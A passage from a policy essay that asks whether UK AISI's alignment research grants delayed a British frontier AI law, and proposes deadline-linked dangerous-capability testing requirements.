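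The timing also makes it unlikely that the grants caused the lack of a bill. Britain set out what it called a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI in 2022 and turned its attention to frontier systems in early 2023, according to Schuett and colleagues. It then went more than two years without a frontier AI law before the first alignment grants.

The fund may still have made it easier for ministers to keep waiting. Evidence for that would be a minister citing the research as a reason for delay, or officials dropping a planned bill soon after the launch. The delay may also have other causes. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, and most other leading developers are based in the United States, so ministers may doubt that a British law alone would change much. UK AISI also depends on American companies for access to their models, and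 the government may not want to risk losing that access.

Britain's experience shows that paying for research does not by itself lead to regulation, even when the research body gives the government reasons to act. UK AISI runs the grants, yet it warned the prime minister in November 2026 about the limits of current methods, so the funding has evidently not kept it from giving an unwelcome assessment.

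A government could fund research without delaying regulation by setting a deadline in advance. It could pay for a test of some dangerous ability and pass a law requiring developers to limit any model that fails it. If the test was not ready by the deadline, developers would have to take a simpler precaution until it was, such as isolating every model above a certain size during training.
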